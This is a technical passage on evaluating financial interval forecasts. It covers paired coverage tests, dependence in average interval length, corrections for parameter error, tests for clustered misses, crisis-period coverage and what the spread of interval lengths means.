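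A paired test looks only at the dates on which the methods disagree. Let b be the number of dates on which method A has a hit and method B a miss, and c the number on which the reverse happens. If the methods have equal coverage, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. When disagreements are numerous and independent over time, the ratio

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

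is approximately standard normal. With ten disagreements on 271 dates, the standard error of the difference in coverage is √10/271, or 1.2 points, less than half the figure for independent results.

At the 90% level with the 250-week window, the ordinary conformal method had 236 hits and its leave-one-out version had 234, so b − c = 2. Dai and colleagues' table does not give b + c, but no possible value makes the difference significant. The methods must disagree on at least two dates, so z is at most 2/√2 = 1.41. Any further disagreements must split equally between the methods, which increases the denominator of z without changing the numerator. An exact test gives even weaker evidence of a difference, with a two-sided p-value of 0.5 when the methods disagree on only two dates.

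In an exact test at the 5% level, a difference of five hits between two methods is never significant, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. A difference of six is significant (p = 3.1%) if every disagreement favours the same method. With the 250-week window, the largest difference between any two methods is five hits. With the 100-week window, it is three hits among the three methods other than the plain bootstrap. The backtest therefore cannot rank those three by coverage.

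With the 100-week window, the plain bootstrap differs from the other methods at the 95% level. It missed on 47 dates and the ordinary conformal method on 28, so they disagreed on at most 75 dates, and z is at least 19/√75 = 2.19. The difference is significant whatever the unpublished counts are, provided the disagreements are not strongly clustered.

One extra hit is no evidence of better coverage, however long the sample. Aich and colleagues gained one hit in 1,448 on the S&P 500 when they added a feedback adjustment to their conformal method.

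### Why average length is harder to measure

Hits are often close to independent because each interval is checked against a new return. But with a 250-week window, this week's interval and next week's share 249 of their 250 returns, so the second length adds little information to the first.

Let γ_0 be the variance of the lengths and γ_s the covariance between lengths s dates apart. If these stay constant over time, the variance of the average length is

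(1/P) × [ γ_0 + 2 Σ (1 − s/P) γ_s ], with the sum running from s = 1 to P − 1.

When P is large, the bracketed term approaches the long-run variance, γ_0 + 2Σγ_s. If lengths were independent, every γ_s with s ≥ 1 would be zero, and the standard error would be the standard deviation of the lengths divided by √P. Positive covariances make it larger. Dividing the long-run variance by γ_0 gives the sum of the autocorrelations over all lags, positive, negative and zero. The effective sample size is P divided by this sum.

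A simple case shows how large the sum can be. Suppose length behaves like an average of w independent terms, one for each return in the estimation window. An estimate of variance from the last w returns has this form, since it averages w squared returns. Two intervals issued s dates apart have w − s terms in common, so their correlation is 1 − s/w, and it reaches zero when the windows no longer overlap. With w = 100, the correlation is 0.99 for consecutive weeks and 0.50 for weeks that are 50 apart. The sum is

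1 + 2 × Σ (1 − s/w) = 1 + (w − 1) = w, where s runs from 1 to w − 1.

The effective sample size is therefore about P/w. The S&P 500 backtest has about 4 independent observations with the 100-week window and about 1 with the 250-week window, instead of 421 and 271. Keeping the factors (1 − s/P), which matter when P is not much larger than w, gives 4.6 and 1.6. These small numbers make sense because both backtests build all their intervals from the same 520 returns, enough to fill a 100-week window five times without overlap and a 250-week window twice.

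For the leave-one-out conformal method at the 90% level, the adjustment has the following effect, in percentage points:

| Window | Average length | Length spread | Standard error if lengths were independent | Standard error with P/w observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 100 | 5.26 | 1.21 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| w = 250 | 4.72 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

If the lengths were independent, the difference of 0.54 points between the two windows would be more than seven standard errors. After the adjustment for dependence, the difference is smaller than the standard error of either average, so the table is not good evidence that the longer window produces shorter intervals in general.

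Even 0.67 is probably too low, because the calculation uses the spread of lengths within a sample that contains barely one independent stretch, and that spread understates how much lengths vary over many stretches. In the moving-average case with w = 250, the variance within 271 dates averages only 36% of the true variance.

Volatility clustering makes interval lengths vary more. If turbulent spells are short compared with the window, clustering raises the variance of the lengths and their long-run variance by about the same factor, so the effective sample size stays close to P/w. Spells that last as long as the window or longer reduce the effective sample size below P/w.

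### Where P/w overstates the problem

Many methods give the latest return much more influence than 1/w. The four methods in the S&P 500 backtest give more weight to past weeks that resemble the current one, so an unusual week changes the next interval but may have little effect on the one after. Suppose half the variance of length comes from such brief reactions and half from the slowly changing window. The autocorrelations then add up to about w/2, so the effective sample size doubles but is still very small, about 8 for the 100-week window and 2 for the 250-week window.

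A GARCH interval depends on w mainly through its estimated coefficients. If the coefficients are known and add up to 0.95, as in the example in the first section, the autocorrelation of the variance is 0.95 at one day, 0.95² at two, and so on. These autocorrelations sum to 1.95/0.05 = 39 over all lags, whatever the window, so 1,448 days give an effective sample size of about 37. Estimating the coefficients on a rolling window adds a slower component to the lengths and reduces the effective sample size.

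Comparisons between methods are much more precise than the individual averages, because the effects of slow movements in volatility largely cancel. When volatility rises, every reasonable method lengthens its intervals. If two average lengths each have a standard error of 0.6 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(2 × 0.05), or 0.19 points. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.08 points. In the extreme case where one method's intervals are always 10% longer than the other's, even a short backtest gives the exact ratio, although it measures neither average precisely.

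Computing the standard error of a difference between two average lengths requires the lengths for each date, not just the averages and spreads in a published table. With the 100-week window at the 90% level, the leave-one-out bootstrap's intervals were on average 0.56 points longer than the plain bootstrap's, and the two spreads were 1.31 and 1.15. The standard deviation of the date-by-date difference could be anywhere from 0.16, if the lengths were perfectly positively correlated, to 2.46, if they were perfectly negatively correlated. With four effective observations, the difference of 0.56 is therefore between 0.5 and 7 standard errors. The true figure is probably near the upper end, because both methods use the same data.

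### Corrections in small samples

The usual correction for dependence, from Newey and West, estimates the covariances up to a maximum lag L and sums them with weights that decline steadily towards zero. The difficulty is choosing L. Aich and colleagues use a common rule, 4 × (P/100)^(2/9) rounded down, which gives seven lags for their 1,448 dates. For the S&P 500 backtest, the rule gives five lags for P = 421 and four for P = 271.

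These lags are far too few for average length. If the correlations decline as in the moving-average case, a five-lag correction gives a sum of 5.9 when the true sum is 100, so the standard error would still be too small by a factor of about four. A four-lag correction gives 5.0 when the true sum is 250, which would leave the standard error too small by a factor of about seven.

Adding lags helps only up to a point. With 99 lags and w = 100, the declining weights recover two-thirds of the sum, even if the forecaster knows every correlation exactly. Estimated covariances do worse because the forecaster measures them around the sample average. With the usual estimates, which divide by P at every lag, the unweighted covariances over all possible lags always sum to exactly zero. A forecaster who keeps adding lags therefore ends up estimating zero uncertainty, unless the weights prevent it. Long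 lags also leave few pairs to estimate from; with 271 dates, only 21 pairs of lengths are 250 weeks apart.

The problem also affects tests that compare the losses of two forecasts. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed such a test for methods that use a limited estimation window, and McCracken (2019) examined its performance in simulations. The simulations compared a constant forecast of zero with the average of the last R observations, and McCracken chose the true mean so that both had the same expected squared error. Rolling estimation made the loss differences correlated over R − 1 lags, even for one-step forecasts. Correcting for this correlation with many lags was inaccurate in small samples, and correcting with few lags was inaccurate in large samples. Using R lags was impossible when R exceeded the number of forecasts, P.

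The results were nonetheless fairly good for one-step forecasts. A test that should have rejected 5% of the time did so 3% to 7% of the time in most settings, and up to 9% with only 25 evaluation dates. At longer horizons the rate rose as high as 20%. The test also had little power, usually detecting a difference in accuracy between the two methods less than 20% of the time, except in the largest samples.

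McCracken's one-step results are probably too favourable a guide to how precisely average length is measured. The loss difference on each date includes the new return multiplied by the rolling average, and this unpredictable term masks much of the slowly fading correlation between dates. An interval's length contains no such term because it is fixed before the return arrives.

A block bootstrap estimates the error by resampling runs of consecutive dates, which preserves the dependence within each run. It requires many runs, each long compared with the dependence. If the dependence lasts 100 weeks, 421 dates contain only about four separate runs of that length, and with a 250-week window, 271 dates contain only one. Using shorter runs would give more of them but would break up the correlation between dates.

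Tests on paired differences are often the most practical choice. The Diebold–Mariano test averages the difference between two methods across dates and computes a Newey–West standard error from the differences. It can detect very small effects when the methods are nearly identical. For the euro–dollar exchange rate, Aich and colleagues found a statistically significant difference of 0.0007 percentage points in the average interval score between their conformal method and the version with feedback, which has no practical importance against a score of about 2.53. Pairing does not remove all the slow movement, because the difference in length can keep the same sign for months if one method reacts faster to volatility than the other.

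### How often naive error bars fail

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Intervals for Prediction Errors in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the harm from ignoring dependence. They studied the average error of point forecasts, but the same calculation applies to average length. In each simulation they generated 2,000 observations from a linear model with correlated noise, repeatedly fitted a forecaster to 40 observations, and measured its average error on the next 5 or 20. They then computed a 90% error bar, which should miss the expected error in 10% of simulations.

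Error bars that treated the results as independent missed the true value in 23% to 45% of simulations, depending on the setting. Adding estimated covariances reduced the miss rate to between 14% and 16%. The worst case had smooth noise and a test stretch of five observations. In that setting, the correction cut the miss rate from 45% to 16% and increased the average width of the error bar from 0.29 to 0.57.

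The correction helped a great deal but did not fully restore the stated 90%. The simulations also had favourable conditions, since 2,000 observations are enough for 50 separate windows of 40. The S&P 500 backtest has only about five separate windows of 100 weeks or two of 250, so a corrected error bar for average length is likely to fail more often there.

### The expected average and the next average

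The average length over the 271 evaluated weeks is known exactly. It is uncertain only as an estimate for other weeks, and the size of the error depends on which weeks those are.

Xu and colleagues distinguish the expected error, which is the average error over all the histories that the same process could have produced, from the stochastic error, which is the average error that the forecaster will experience over the next few dates. Even a correct standard error describes uncertainty about the expected error, not the stochastic error, which varies much more. In the simulations, naive 90% error bars failed to contain the stochastic error in 88% to 94% of cases, and the corrected ones failed in 84% to 92%.

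An investor often cares about the second target, such as the average length of next month's intervals. For this target, Xu and colleagues recommend quantile regression. The forecaster computes the average error over many past stretches of the chosen length and relates it to the average error just before each stretch. The regression then gives a range for the average error over the next stretch, given recent errors. In the same simulations, the actual average error fell outside this range between 9% and 12% of the time, close to the intended 10%.

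The method assumes that the process does not change over time, which fits stock returns poorly. Xu and colleagues applied it to volatility forecasts for four US-listed shares, using a GARCH model fitted to the last 1,000 trading days. For Nvidia, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae, the 90% ranges contained the average error of the next seven days only about 85% of the time. Adjusting the ranges after each hit or miss raised long-run coverage to 90%.

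### Parameter error as a nuisance or as part of the method

Suppose returns are independent and normal with a known mean of zero, and a forecaster estimates their standard deviation from 20 past returns. Multiplying the estimate by 1.645 to form 90% intervals gives an expected coverage of only about 88%, even though the model is correct. A test of the whole method, including its short window, should detect this shortfall, while a test of the model alone should accept the model.

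Kenneth West's 1996 framework for comparing forecasts takes the first view. Its hypotheses concern a model's accuracy at the true values of its parameters, so error in the estimates is a nuisance to correct for. Escanciano and Olmo (2010), in *Backtesting parametric value-at-risk with estimation risk*, apply the idea to coverage tests. They find that ignoring parameter error can make the standard tests misleading. In their simulations, a corrected test can reject correct models at closer to the intended rate and also reject wrong models more often. Their application to the S&P 500 shows that the correction also matters for banks' capital requirements.

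The size of the correction depends on how the forecaster updates the estimates. Take 90% intervals for independent normal returns with a window of 250. The estimated standard deviation has a typical error of 4.5%, and such an error changes coverage by about 1.5 points. As with point forecasts, such errors accumulate under a fixed scheme and partly offset each other under a rolling one. Applying West and McCracken's formulas to hits gives these standard errors for average coverage, in percentage points:

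| Evaluation dates | Simple formula | Fixed | Expanding | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.90 | 2.43 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.79 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

With a fixed estimation sample, the error in average coverage never falls below 1.5 percentage points, however many dates the forecaster evaluates. A test based on the simple formula would therefore reject a correct model far too often. With a rolling window, the same test would reject a correct model slightly less often than intended. These figures assume constant volatility. In real markets, changes in volatility can make many intervals too narrow or too wide at the same time, which increases the error.

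In the working paper that preceded their article, Giacomini and White (2003) test the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of window. A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are estimated imprecisely, and the user bears the consequences whether the error comes from the model or the estimates. In their framework the estimation window stays limited as the evaluation sample grows, so parameter error never disappears.

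McCracken's example shows how the two views can lead to opposite choices. If the true mean return is not zero, the model that estimates the mean is correct, and West's criterion favours it. However, estimating the mean adds σ²/R to the expected squared error, where σ is the standard deviation of returns, while forecasting zero adds the square of the true mean. With a daily standard deviation of 1% and a window of 250 days, the estimated mean gives better forecasts only if the true mean exceeds 0.063% a day, or about 16% a year. Most stock indices have a lower mean return, so forecasting zero would be more accurate for them even though that model is wrong.

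Giacomini and White also test whether two methods have the same expected loss on every date, given everything known at the time. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that this hypothesis cannot be true when the forecaster uses a rolling window. In a follow-up, McCracken (2020) constructs a case in which it does hold, but stresses how unlikely such cases are. Equal average loss over time is a less demanding hypothesis, and McCracken's earlier simulations show that it can hold with a rolling window. With a fixed estimation sample, the test of equal average loss also fails, because the same parameter error affects every date and the test eventually rejects the hypothesis even when it is true.

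Giacomini and White's view is usually more relevant to someone choosing a method. On that view, the S&P 500 results for 100-week and 250-week windows are for different methods, even where the model is the same, and a shortfall in coverage caused by a short window counts against the method. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's model is wrong has more reason to correct for parameter error.

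## Can coverage be right on average and wrong for months?

Average coverage depends on the number of misses, not on their dates. Suppose two backtests each score 250 daily intervals at a nominal level of 90%, and each records 25 misses. In the first, the misses are scattered through the year. In the second, all 25 fall within one turbulent stretch of ten weeks, so coverage is 50% during that stretch and 100% for the rest of the year. Average coverage is exactly 90% in both, and Kupiec's test, which only counts misses, rejects neither. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes errors like those in the second backtest as biases that cancel out.

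### Christoffersen's tests

Christoffersen's 1998 paper offers a way to detect such clusters from the record of hits and misses alone. If the probability of a miss is α on every date, whatever happened before, then a miss should be no more likely after a miss than after a hit. To test this, the forecaster counts the four possible pairs of consecutive results. For the two backtests, with one extra hit on the day before the first scored date, there are 250 pairs:

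| | Scattered misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, then hit (n_HH) | 202 | 212 |
| Hit, then miss (n_HM) | 23 | 13 |
| Miss, then hit (n_MH) | 23 | 13 |
| Miss, then miss (n_MM) | 2 | 12 |
| Miss rate after a hit (a) | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Miss rate after a miss (b) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The independence test compares how probable the record is with two separate miss rates, a and b, and with a single rate c, which is 10% here:

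ℓ_2 = n_HH log(1 − a) + n_HM log a + n_MH log(1 − b) + n_MM log b

ℓ_1 = (n_HH + n_MH) log(1 − c) + (n_HM + n_MM) log c

LR_ind = 2 × (ℓ_2 − ℓ_1)

If misses are independent, LR_ind has the same approximate distribution as Kupiec's statistic, so a test at the 5% level again rejects independence when LR_ind exceeds 3.84. For the clustered backtest, ℓ_2 is −66.99 and ℓ_1 is −81.27, so LR_ind is 28.6. For the scattered backtest, LR_ind is 0.13.

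A method that missed 30% of returns at random would pass the independence test, because c is the observed miss rate, not the stated one. Christoffersen's conditional-coverage test therefore adds LR_ind to Kupiec's statistic and compares the sum with 5.99, the 5% cutoff for a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Kupiec's statistic is zero in both backtests, so the sums are again 28.6 and 0.13. Christoffersen demonstrated the tests on exchange-rate forecasting procedures that risk managers used.

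In real data, intervals with good average coverage often have clustered misses. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) evaluates 68% intervals for several US economic series. Coverage for the federal funds rate, the US central bank's policy rate, stays close to 68% at all horizons, but the interest-rate forecasts often fail the independence test. Some of that clustering may occur even with a correct method, because forecasts made several periods ahead for neighbouring dates share many of the same shocks and so tend to miss together.

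A lack of clustering among misses can also be uninformative. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines hourly 95% intervals for the prices of contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Plain GARCH intervals show almost no clustering, but only because they contain the price in 99% of hours and leave few misses to cluster. The paper gets a better result from a model that sets the general level of volatility from the contract's structure and uses GARCH to adjust the timing. That model's intervals contain the price in 95.5% of hours, and their misses are close to independent.

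The same paper warns against adding up transition counts from many contracts. Suppose misses are independent within each of two contracts, with a miss rate of 1% in one and 9% in the other. When the contracts are pooled, 5% of dates are misses, but the miss rate after a miss is 8.2%, because most misses come from the second contract. The pooled test would find clustering that neither contract has.

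### Patterns that a first-order test misses

Christoffersen's first-order independence test compares each date only with the one before, so it can fail to detect large changes in coverage. In the two-state market from the first section, the fixed range has 90% average coverage, but its miss rate is 0.9% on calm days and 19.1% on turbulent ones. If the market's state were drawn afresh each morning, a miss yesterday would not change the chance of a miss today, and the test could never detect the difference between calm and turbulent days, however long the sample. If each state lasted twenty days on average, the miss rate would be 17.5% the day after a miss and 9.2% the day after a hit. With 250 dates, the test would detect a difference of that size only about one time in four.

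Christoffersen's independence test can also fail to detect calendar patterns. Suppose a method with a nominal level of 95% misses on 12 of a year's 50 Mondays and on no other day. Average coverage is 95.2%, but Monday coverage is 76%. No two misses fall on consecutive trading days, and LR_ind is only 1.2. Clements and Taylor (2003) studied a similar problem in intraday returns on FTSE 100 index futures, whose volatility follows a regular daily pattern. They show that Christoffersen's approach is inappropriate there and propose a regression-based test and a modified version of the independence test. The choice of test changed their conclusions about several GARCH forecasts.

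The data that Aich and colleagues used contain a similar pattern. All their series share one list of dates, so the Bitcoin series has gaps even though Bitcoin trades every day. The variance of its returns is 15.4 after a one-day gap and 33.5 after a three-day gap, typically a weekend. None of the methods in the study uses the length of the gap. If the returns were normally distributed, an interval just wide enough to contain 95% of the one-day returns would contain only about 82% of the three-day returns.

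Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, proposed a test that can look for any such pattern. Their dynamic-quantile test concerns a single limit, such as the lower end of an interval, which the return should fall below with probability θ. It has four steps:

1. For each date, record 1 − θ if the return fell below the limit and −θ if it did not. These values average zero if the miss rate is right.
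2. Regress them on things known when the forecaster issued the limit. The usual choice is a constant, the four previous values and the limit itself.
3. Add up the squared fitted values and divide the sum by θ(1 − θ).
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of regressors. With six regressors, a test at the 5% level rejects above 12.6.

If the limit is correct, nothing known in advance helps to predict a miss, and every coefficient should be close to zero. The constant checks the miss rate, the lagged values check for clusters up to four dates long, and the limit checks whether misses are more common when the limit is close to zero or far from it. An evaluator can add other variables, and Engle and Manganelli suggest yearly markers and volatility estimates. The limit in the Monday example would probably pass the standard version of the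 test, because the four lags stop one trading day short of a week, but adding a variable that marks Mondays would expose the fault. The test needs only the limits and the returns, so a regulator can run it without knowing the bank's model.

Engle and Manganelli include the limit among the regressors because forecasts that ignore the market can pass tests based only on hits and misses. A forecaster could draw a random number each morning and, with probability 95%, issue a limit so low that no return could fall below it, and otherwise issue one so high that every return must. Misses would then occur at random on 5% of dates, and the forecasts would pass both of Christoffersen's tests, even though anyone who sees the limit knows whether it will fail. Nobody would issue such forecasts, but random error in an estimated limit has a milder form of the same effect. When the estimate happens to be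 too close to zero, a miss is more likely than stated.

The difference between the tests matters on real returns. Engle and Manganelli fitted several models of the lower limit to daily returns on the S&P 500, General Motors and IBM from April 1986, and kept the last 500 days, up to April 1999, for evaluation. On the S&P 500, a GARCH-type model of the 5% limit had 29 misses where 25 were expected, well within the range of chance, but the dynamic-quantile test rejected it with a p-value of 0.0001. Engle and Manganelli attribute such failures to a sudden rise in volatility near the end of the sample. A simple rule that moves the limit outwards after each miss and slightly inwards otherwise did better at the 5% level, with 23 misses and a p-value of 0.024. At the 1% level it had 6 misses where 5 were expected, but a p-value of 0.0035. The chi-squared approximation behind that last p-value is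 unreliable with so few misses.

### Thirteen series on the same dates

Aich and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared ten methods on four stock indices, three cryptocurrencies, three commodity futures and three exchange rates. All ten methods forecast the same 1,448 dates at a nominal level of 95%. The comparison is large enough to show how methods with similar average coverage differ in when their misses occur.

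The paper's own method, TCP, is conformalized quantile regression, except that the conformal step may lengthen the fitted range but never shorten it. The two methods gave different intervals on only 3.7% of forecasts. At each date TCP takes the latest 252 observations, fits the quantiles to the first 192 and ranks errors on the last 60. Historical simulation also uses 252 returns. The GARCH model re-estimates its coefficients every 25 dates and uses up to 750 returns, so any advantage it has may come partly from the longer window.

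TCP's average coverage is closer to 95% than that of the volatility models. Across the thirteen series, the difference averages 0.34 percentage points for TCP, compared with 0.55 for GARCH with Student-t errors and 1.48 for historical simulation. Adaptive conformal prediction does slightly worse than GARCH, at 0.60.

### February to April 2020

The ranking on the S&P 500 was very different when the Covid-19 pandemic reached financial markets. The table gives coverage over the 55 dates in the data from February to April 2020, with the number of hits in brackets.

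| Method | S&P 500, all dates | S&P 500, Feb–Apr 2020 | Gold, all dates | Gold, Feb–Apr 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 95.2% | 80.0% (44) | 94.3% | 87.3% (48) |
| Adaptive conformal | 94.4% | 90.9% (50) | 94.0% | 90.9% (50) |
| GARCH with Student-t errors | 95.0% | 94.5% (52) | 92.9% | 70.9% (39) |
| RiskMetrics | 94.3% | 85.5% (47) | 92.5% | 85.5% (47) |
| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 65.5% (36) | 93.2% | 69.1% (38) |

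These 55 dates are under 4% of the sample, so even very poor coverage on them barely affects the average. On the S&P 500, TCP had 11 of its 69 misses in these three months. Its coverage over the other 1,393 dates was 95.8%, slightly above the nominal level, which made up for the shortfall.

TCP's design explains much of its poor result on the S&P 500. The quantile model trains on data that end 60 observations before the forecast, so in March 2020 its training data did not yet include the crisis. Without the conformal step, its intervals in the crisis averaged 3.19 percentage points, against 3.16 over the whole sample, and contained only 38% of returns. The conformal step had to supply all the extra length. It lengthens the interval by the third-largest of the 60 latest errors, so one or two extreme days have little effect. Once several extreme days are among those 60, the intervals stay long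 until those days drop out, even if the market has calmed down. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) shows that rolling conformal intervals can cover too little or too much, depending on which way the distribution of errors is drifting.

Historical simulation reacts even more slowly. The average width of its S&P 500 intervals rose only from 5.1 points to 5.9, while that of GARCH intervals tripled from 4.6 to 13.6. Engle and Manganelli also point out that, with a one-year window, the method's estimated risk drops sharply a year after a very bad day because that day leaves the window.

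On gold, the order reversed and TCP did better than GARCH. GARCH intervals widened only from 3.9 to 4.7 points, while TCP's widened from 4.7 to 6.8. Filtered historical simulation, which uses the same GARCH volatility, matched GARCH's 94.5% coverage on the S&P 500 and also did badly on gold, with 80.0%. On Bitcoin, GARCH was again ahead of TCP, with 94.5% against 89.1%. Aich and colleagues conclude that the crisis results do not support a single ranking across markets.

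### How little 55 dates can establish

At a nominal level of 95%, a correct method misses 2.75 of 55 dates on average, and its coverage has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Even if the dates were independent, 44 hits would be compatible with a true coverage of about 68% to 88%, and 52 hits with 85% to 98%. TCP clearly fell short of 95% on the S&P 500 in this period, but 55 dates are too few to estimate the shortfall precisely.

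The differences between methods are even less certain. On the S&P 500, GARCH had 3 misses and TCP 11, so the two disagreed on at least 8 dates and at most 14. The paired test from the previous section gives a p-value of 0.8% for 8 disagreements and 5.7% for 14. On gold, with 16 misses against 7, the p-value is between 0.4% and 9.3%. The test treats each disagreement as a separate coin toss, which overstates the evidence in a crisis, because one burst of volatility can produce several misses in a row for whichever method reacts too slowly. The 55 dates also come from a single episode, and the next crisis may build up faster or more slowly.

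### Misses below and above the interval

Correct two-sided coverage can also hide unbalanced tails. With 1,448 dates and a nominal level of 95%, balanced tails would mean about 36 misses on each side. Aich and colleagues report the misses below the interval, and subtracting them from all misses gives the number above. For the S&P 500:

| Method | Misses below | Misses above | Independence test, lower limit (p-value) | Dynamic-quantile test, lower limit (p-value) |
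|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 49 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.0008 |
| GARCH with Student-t errors | 56 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| RiskMetrics | 57 | 25 | 0.86 | 0.0003 |
| Historical simulation | 50 | 49 | 0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 36 | 41 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

TCP's 69 misses are close to the expected 72, but 49 of them are losses. Returns fell below the lower limit on 3.4% of dates, compared with the 2.5% expected if misses were split evenly. If misses were equally likely on either side, a split as uneven as 49 to 20 would occur about once in 2,000 samples. TCP does not guarantee balanced tails, because it moves both limits outwards by the same amount and targets the combined miss rate.

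GARCH with Student-t errors has an even larger imbalance. Its assumed distribution is symmetric, while large falls in the S&P 500 are more common than equally large rises. Filtered historical simulation takes the shape of each tail from past data, which is probably why its misses are nearly balanced. Historical simulation's misses are balanced between the tails but too frequent in both.

The last two columns show the weakness of the first-order independence test, which rejects only historical simulation, while the dynamic-quantile test rejects four of the five methods. Part of the difference arises because the constant in the dynamic-quantile regression also picks up a wrong miss rate.

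A one-sided version of the conformal method separates the two effects. With 60 past errors and a requested miss rate of 2.5%, it sets its limit from the largest error, so under exchangeability its miss rate would be 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Tested against that rate, it passes Kupiec's test and the conditional-coverage test on all thirteen series, but the dynamic-quantile test on only two. Its misses occur at about the right rate and rarely follow one another immediately, but on the other eleven series, past misses or the limit itself help to predict them.

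The lower limits from filtered historical simulation pass all three tests on twelve series, compared with seven for GARCH with Student-t errors and one for TCP. Aich and colleagues caution that small numerical differences in the fit can change the counts for the volatility models. The gap between filtered historical simulation and TCP is too large for such changes to matter.

### Coverage over short periods

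A plot of coverage over a rolling window shows when a method failed, which a test statistic does not. Aich and colleagues plot the share of hits among the latest 30 dates. Such a plot has to be compared with the variation expected by chance, which is large even for a correct method. With 30 dates, each miss lowers coverage by 3.3 percentage points. If misses are independent and the true coverage is 95%, local coverage is 90% or lower 19% of the time and below 87% about 6% of the time. Each miss also stays in the window for 30 dates, so a few misses close together look like a month of poor coverage. The 1,448 dates give 1,419 points on the plot but only 48 non-overlapping windows.

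Longer sub-periods reduce the noise in measured coverage but make short failures harder to see. At 95% coverage, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for a window of 250 dates, against 4.0 for 30 dates, but a month of very poor coverage makes up less than a tenth of the longer window.

### Coverage by volatility regime

A forecaster can also group dates by how volatile the market was when the intervals were issued, rather than by calendar period. For example, the forecaster can sort all dates by the standard deviation of the previous twenty returns, divide them into a calm half and a turbulent half, and compute coverage in each. This can reveal a fault that recurs in many spells too short to stand out on a plot of rolling coverage.

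It can also be much more powerful than the independence test. In the two-state market, the fixed range would miss about 24 times in 125 turbulent days, when 12.5 misses are expected. Testing coverage on those days alone would detect the fault about 85% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the independence test on all 250 days. The gain depends on knowing the state in advance. With real returns, the state has to be estimated from volatility, which puts some days in the wrong group and makes the difference between the groups look smaller.

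The grouping must use only information from before each return. If the forecaster calls a day turbulent because that day's return was large, every method's misses will fall in the turbulent group, even those of the ideal method.

### Choosing the crisis after seeing the data

The same problem arises when an evaluator picks a crisis period with hindsight. People remember early 2020 because returns were extreme, and extreme returns are the most likely to fall outside an interval. Coverage in such a period is likely to fall somewhat short even if the method is correct on every date.

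A correct method is much more likely to show low coverage in its worst period than in a period fixed in advance. Suppose true coverage is 95% and misses are independent. The probability of seven or more misses in a stretch of 55 dates fixed in advance is about 2%. But in a sample of 1,448 dates, the worst 55-date stretch contains at least seven misses about three times in four. A correct method would therefore usually have a stretch at least as bad as TCP's on gold, where seven misses reduced coverage to 87.3%. TCP's 11 misses on the S&P 500 are harder to attribute to chance. The probability of 11 or more is about 1 in 13,000 for a stretch fixed in advance and a little over 1% for the worst of all stretches. GARCH's 16 misses on gold are even less likely under the same assumptions.

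The period's start and end dates also affect measured coverage. If TCP's first ten S&P 500 dates in February were all hits, starting the window after them would lower coverage from 80.0% to 75.6%. If the 55 dates after April were all hits, including them would raise it to 90%. An evaluator can avoid these choices by fixing the periods before running any method, or by defining them with a rule that uses only earlier data, such as every date on which the previous month's volatility exceeded a set level. If the period was singled out because the method failed in it, the fair benchmark is the worst stretch that a correct method would produce in a sample of the same length.

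## Why does the spread of interval lengths matter?

A method can keep its coverage through a crisis only if its intervals lengthen when volatility rises, which increases the standard deviation of their lengths. Estimation error also makes lengths vary, even when volatility is constant. Researchers therefore interpret the spread in opposite ways. Dai and colleagues treat a large spread as a warning that a method may produce very wide intervals. In *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) divide the spread by the average length and treat a larger ratio as a sign of better adaptation to local conditions.

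### Adaptation, error and their covariance

The length of each interval is the length of the ideal interval for that date plus an error. The variance of the lengths therefore has three parts:

variance of length = variance of ideal length + variance of error + 2 × covariance of ideal length and error

The square of the length spread is the sum of the variance of the ideal length, the variance of the error (actual length minus ideal length), and twice the covariance between the ideal length and the error. The variance of the ideal length reflects wanted adaptation, while the variance of the error is noise. The covariance is negative if the method reacts too weakly to volatility and positive if it overreacts. A backtest on real returns gives only the total, because nobody observes the ideal length.

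Interval lengths can have large errors even when their spread is zero. In the two-state market from the first section, the fixed range of 5.23 points is 1.94 points too long on calm days, when the ideal length is 3.29, and 1.35 points too short on turbulent days, when it is 6.58. The variance of these errors is 2.71, the same as the variance of the ideal length, and the covariance between the errors and the ideal length is −2.71. The variance of the interval length is the sum of the two variances and twice the covariance, or 2.71 + 2.71 − 5.42 = 0.

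### What adaptation is worth

In this market, the fixed range has to be 6% longer than the ideal interval's average to reach the same average coverage. The next table compares four methods whose intervals have the same average length, 4.93 points.

| Method | Length spread | Coverage, calm days | Coverage, turbulent days | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal lengths | 1.64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
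| Fixed length | 0 | 98.6% | 78.3% | 88.5% |
| 3.29 or 6.58, chosen by coin toss | 1.64 | 94.9% | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| 6.58 on calm days, 3.29 on turbulent days | 1.64 | 99.9% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Three of the methods have the same average interval length and the same spread of lengths, but their average coverage ranges from 79% to 90%. Variation in length helps only if it follows volatility, and random variation is worse than a fixed length.

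Adapting interval length to volatility helps more when volatility varies more. *Distributional conformal prediction* (2019) gives an example in which the standard deviation of the outcome is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the forecaster knows it in advance. The lengths of the ideal 90% intervals then average 1.64, with a spread of 0.95. A fixed interval must be 1.95 long to achieve the same average coverage, and it contains the outcome only 67% of the time when the standard deviation is close to 1.

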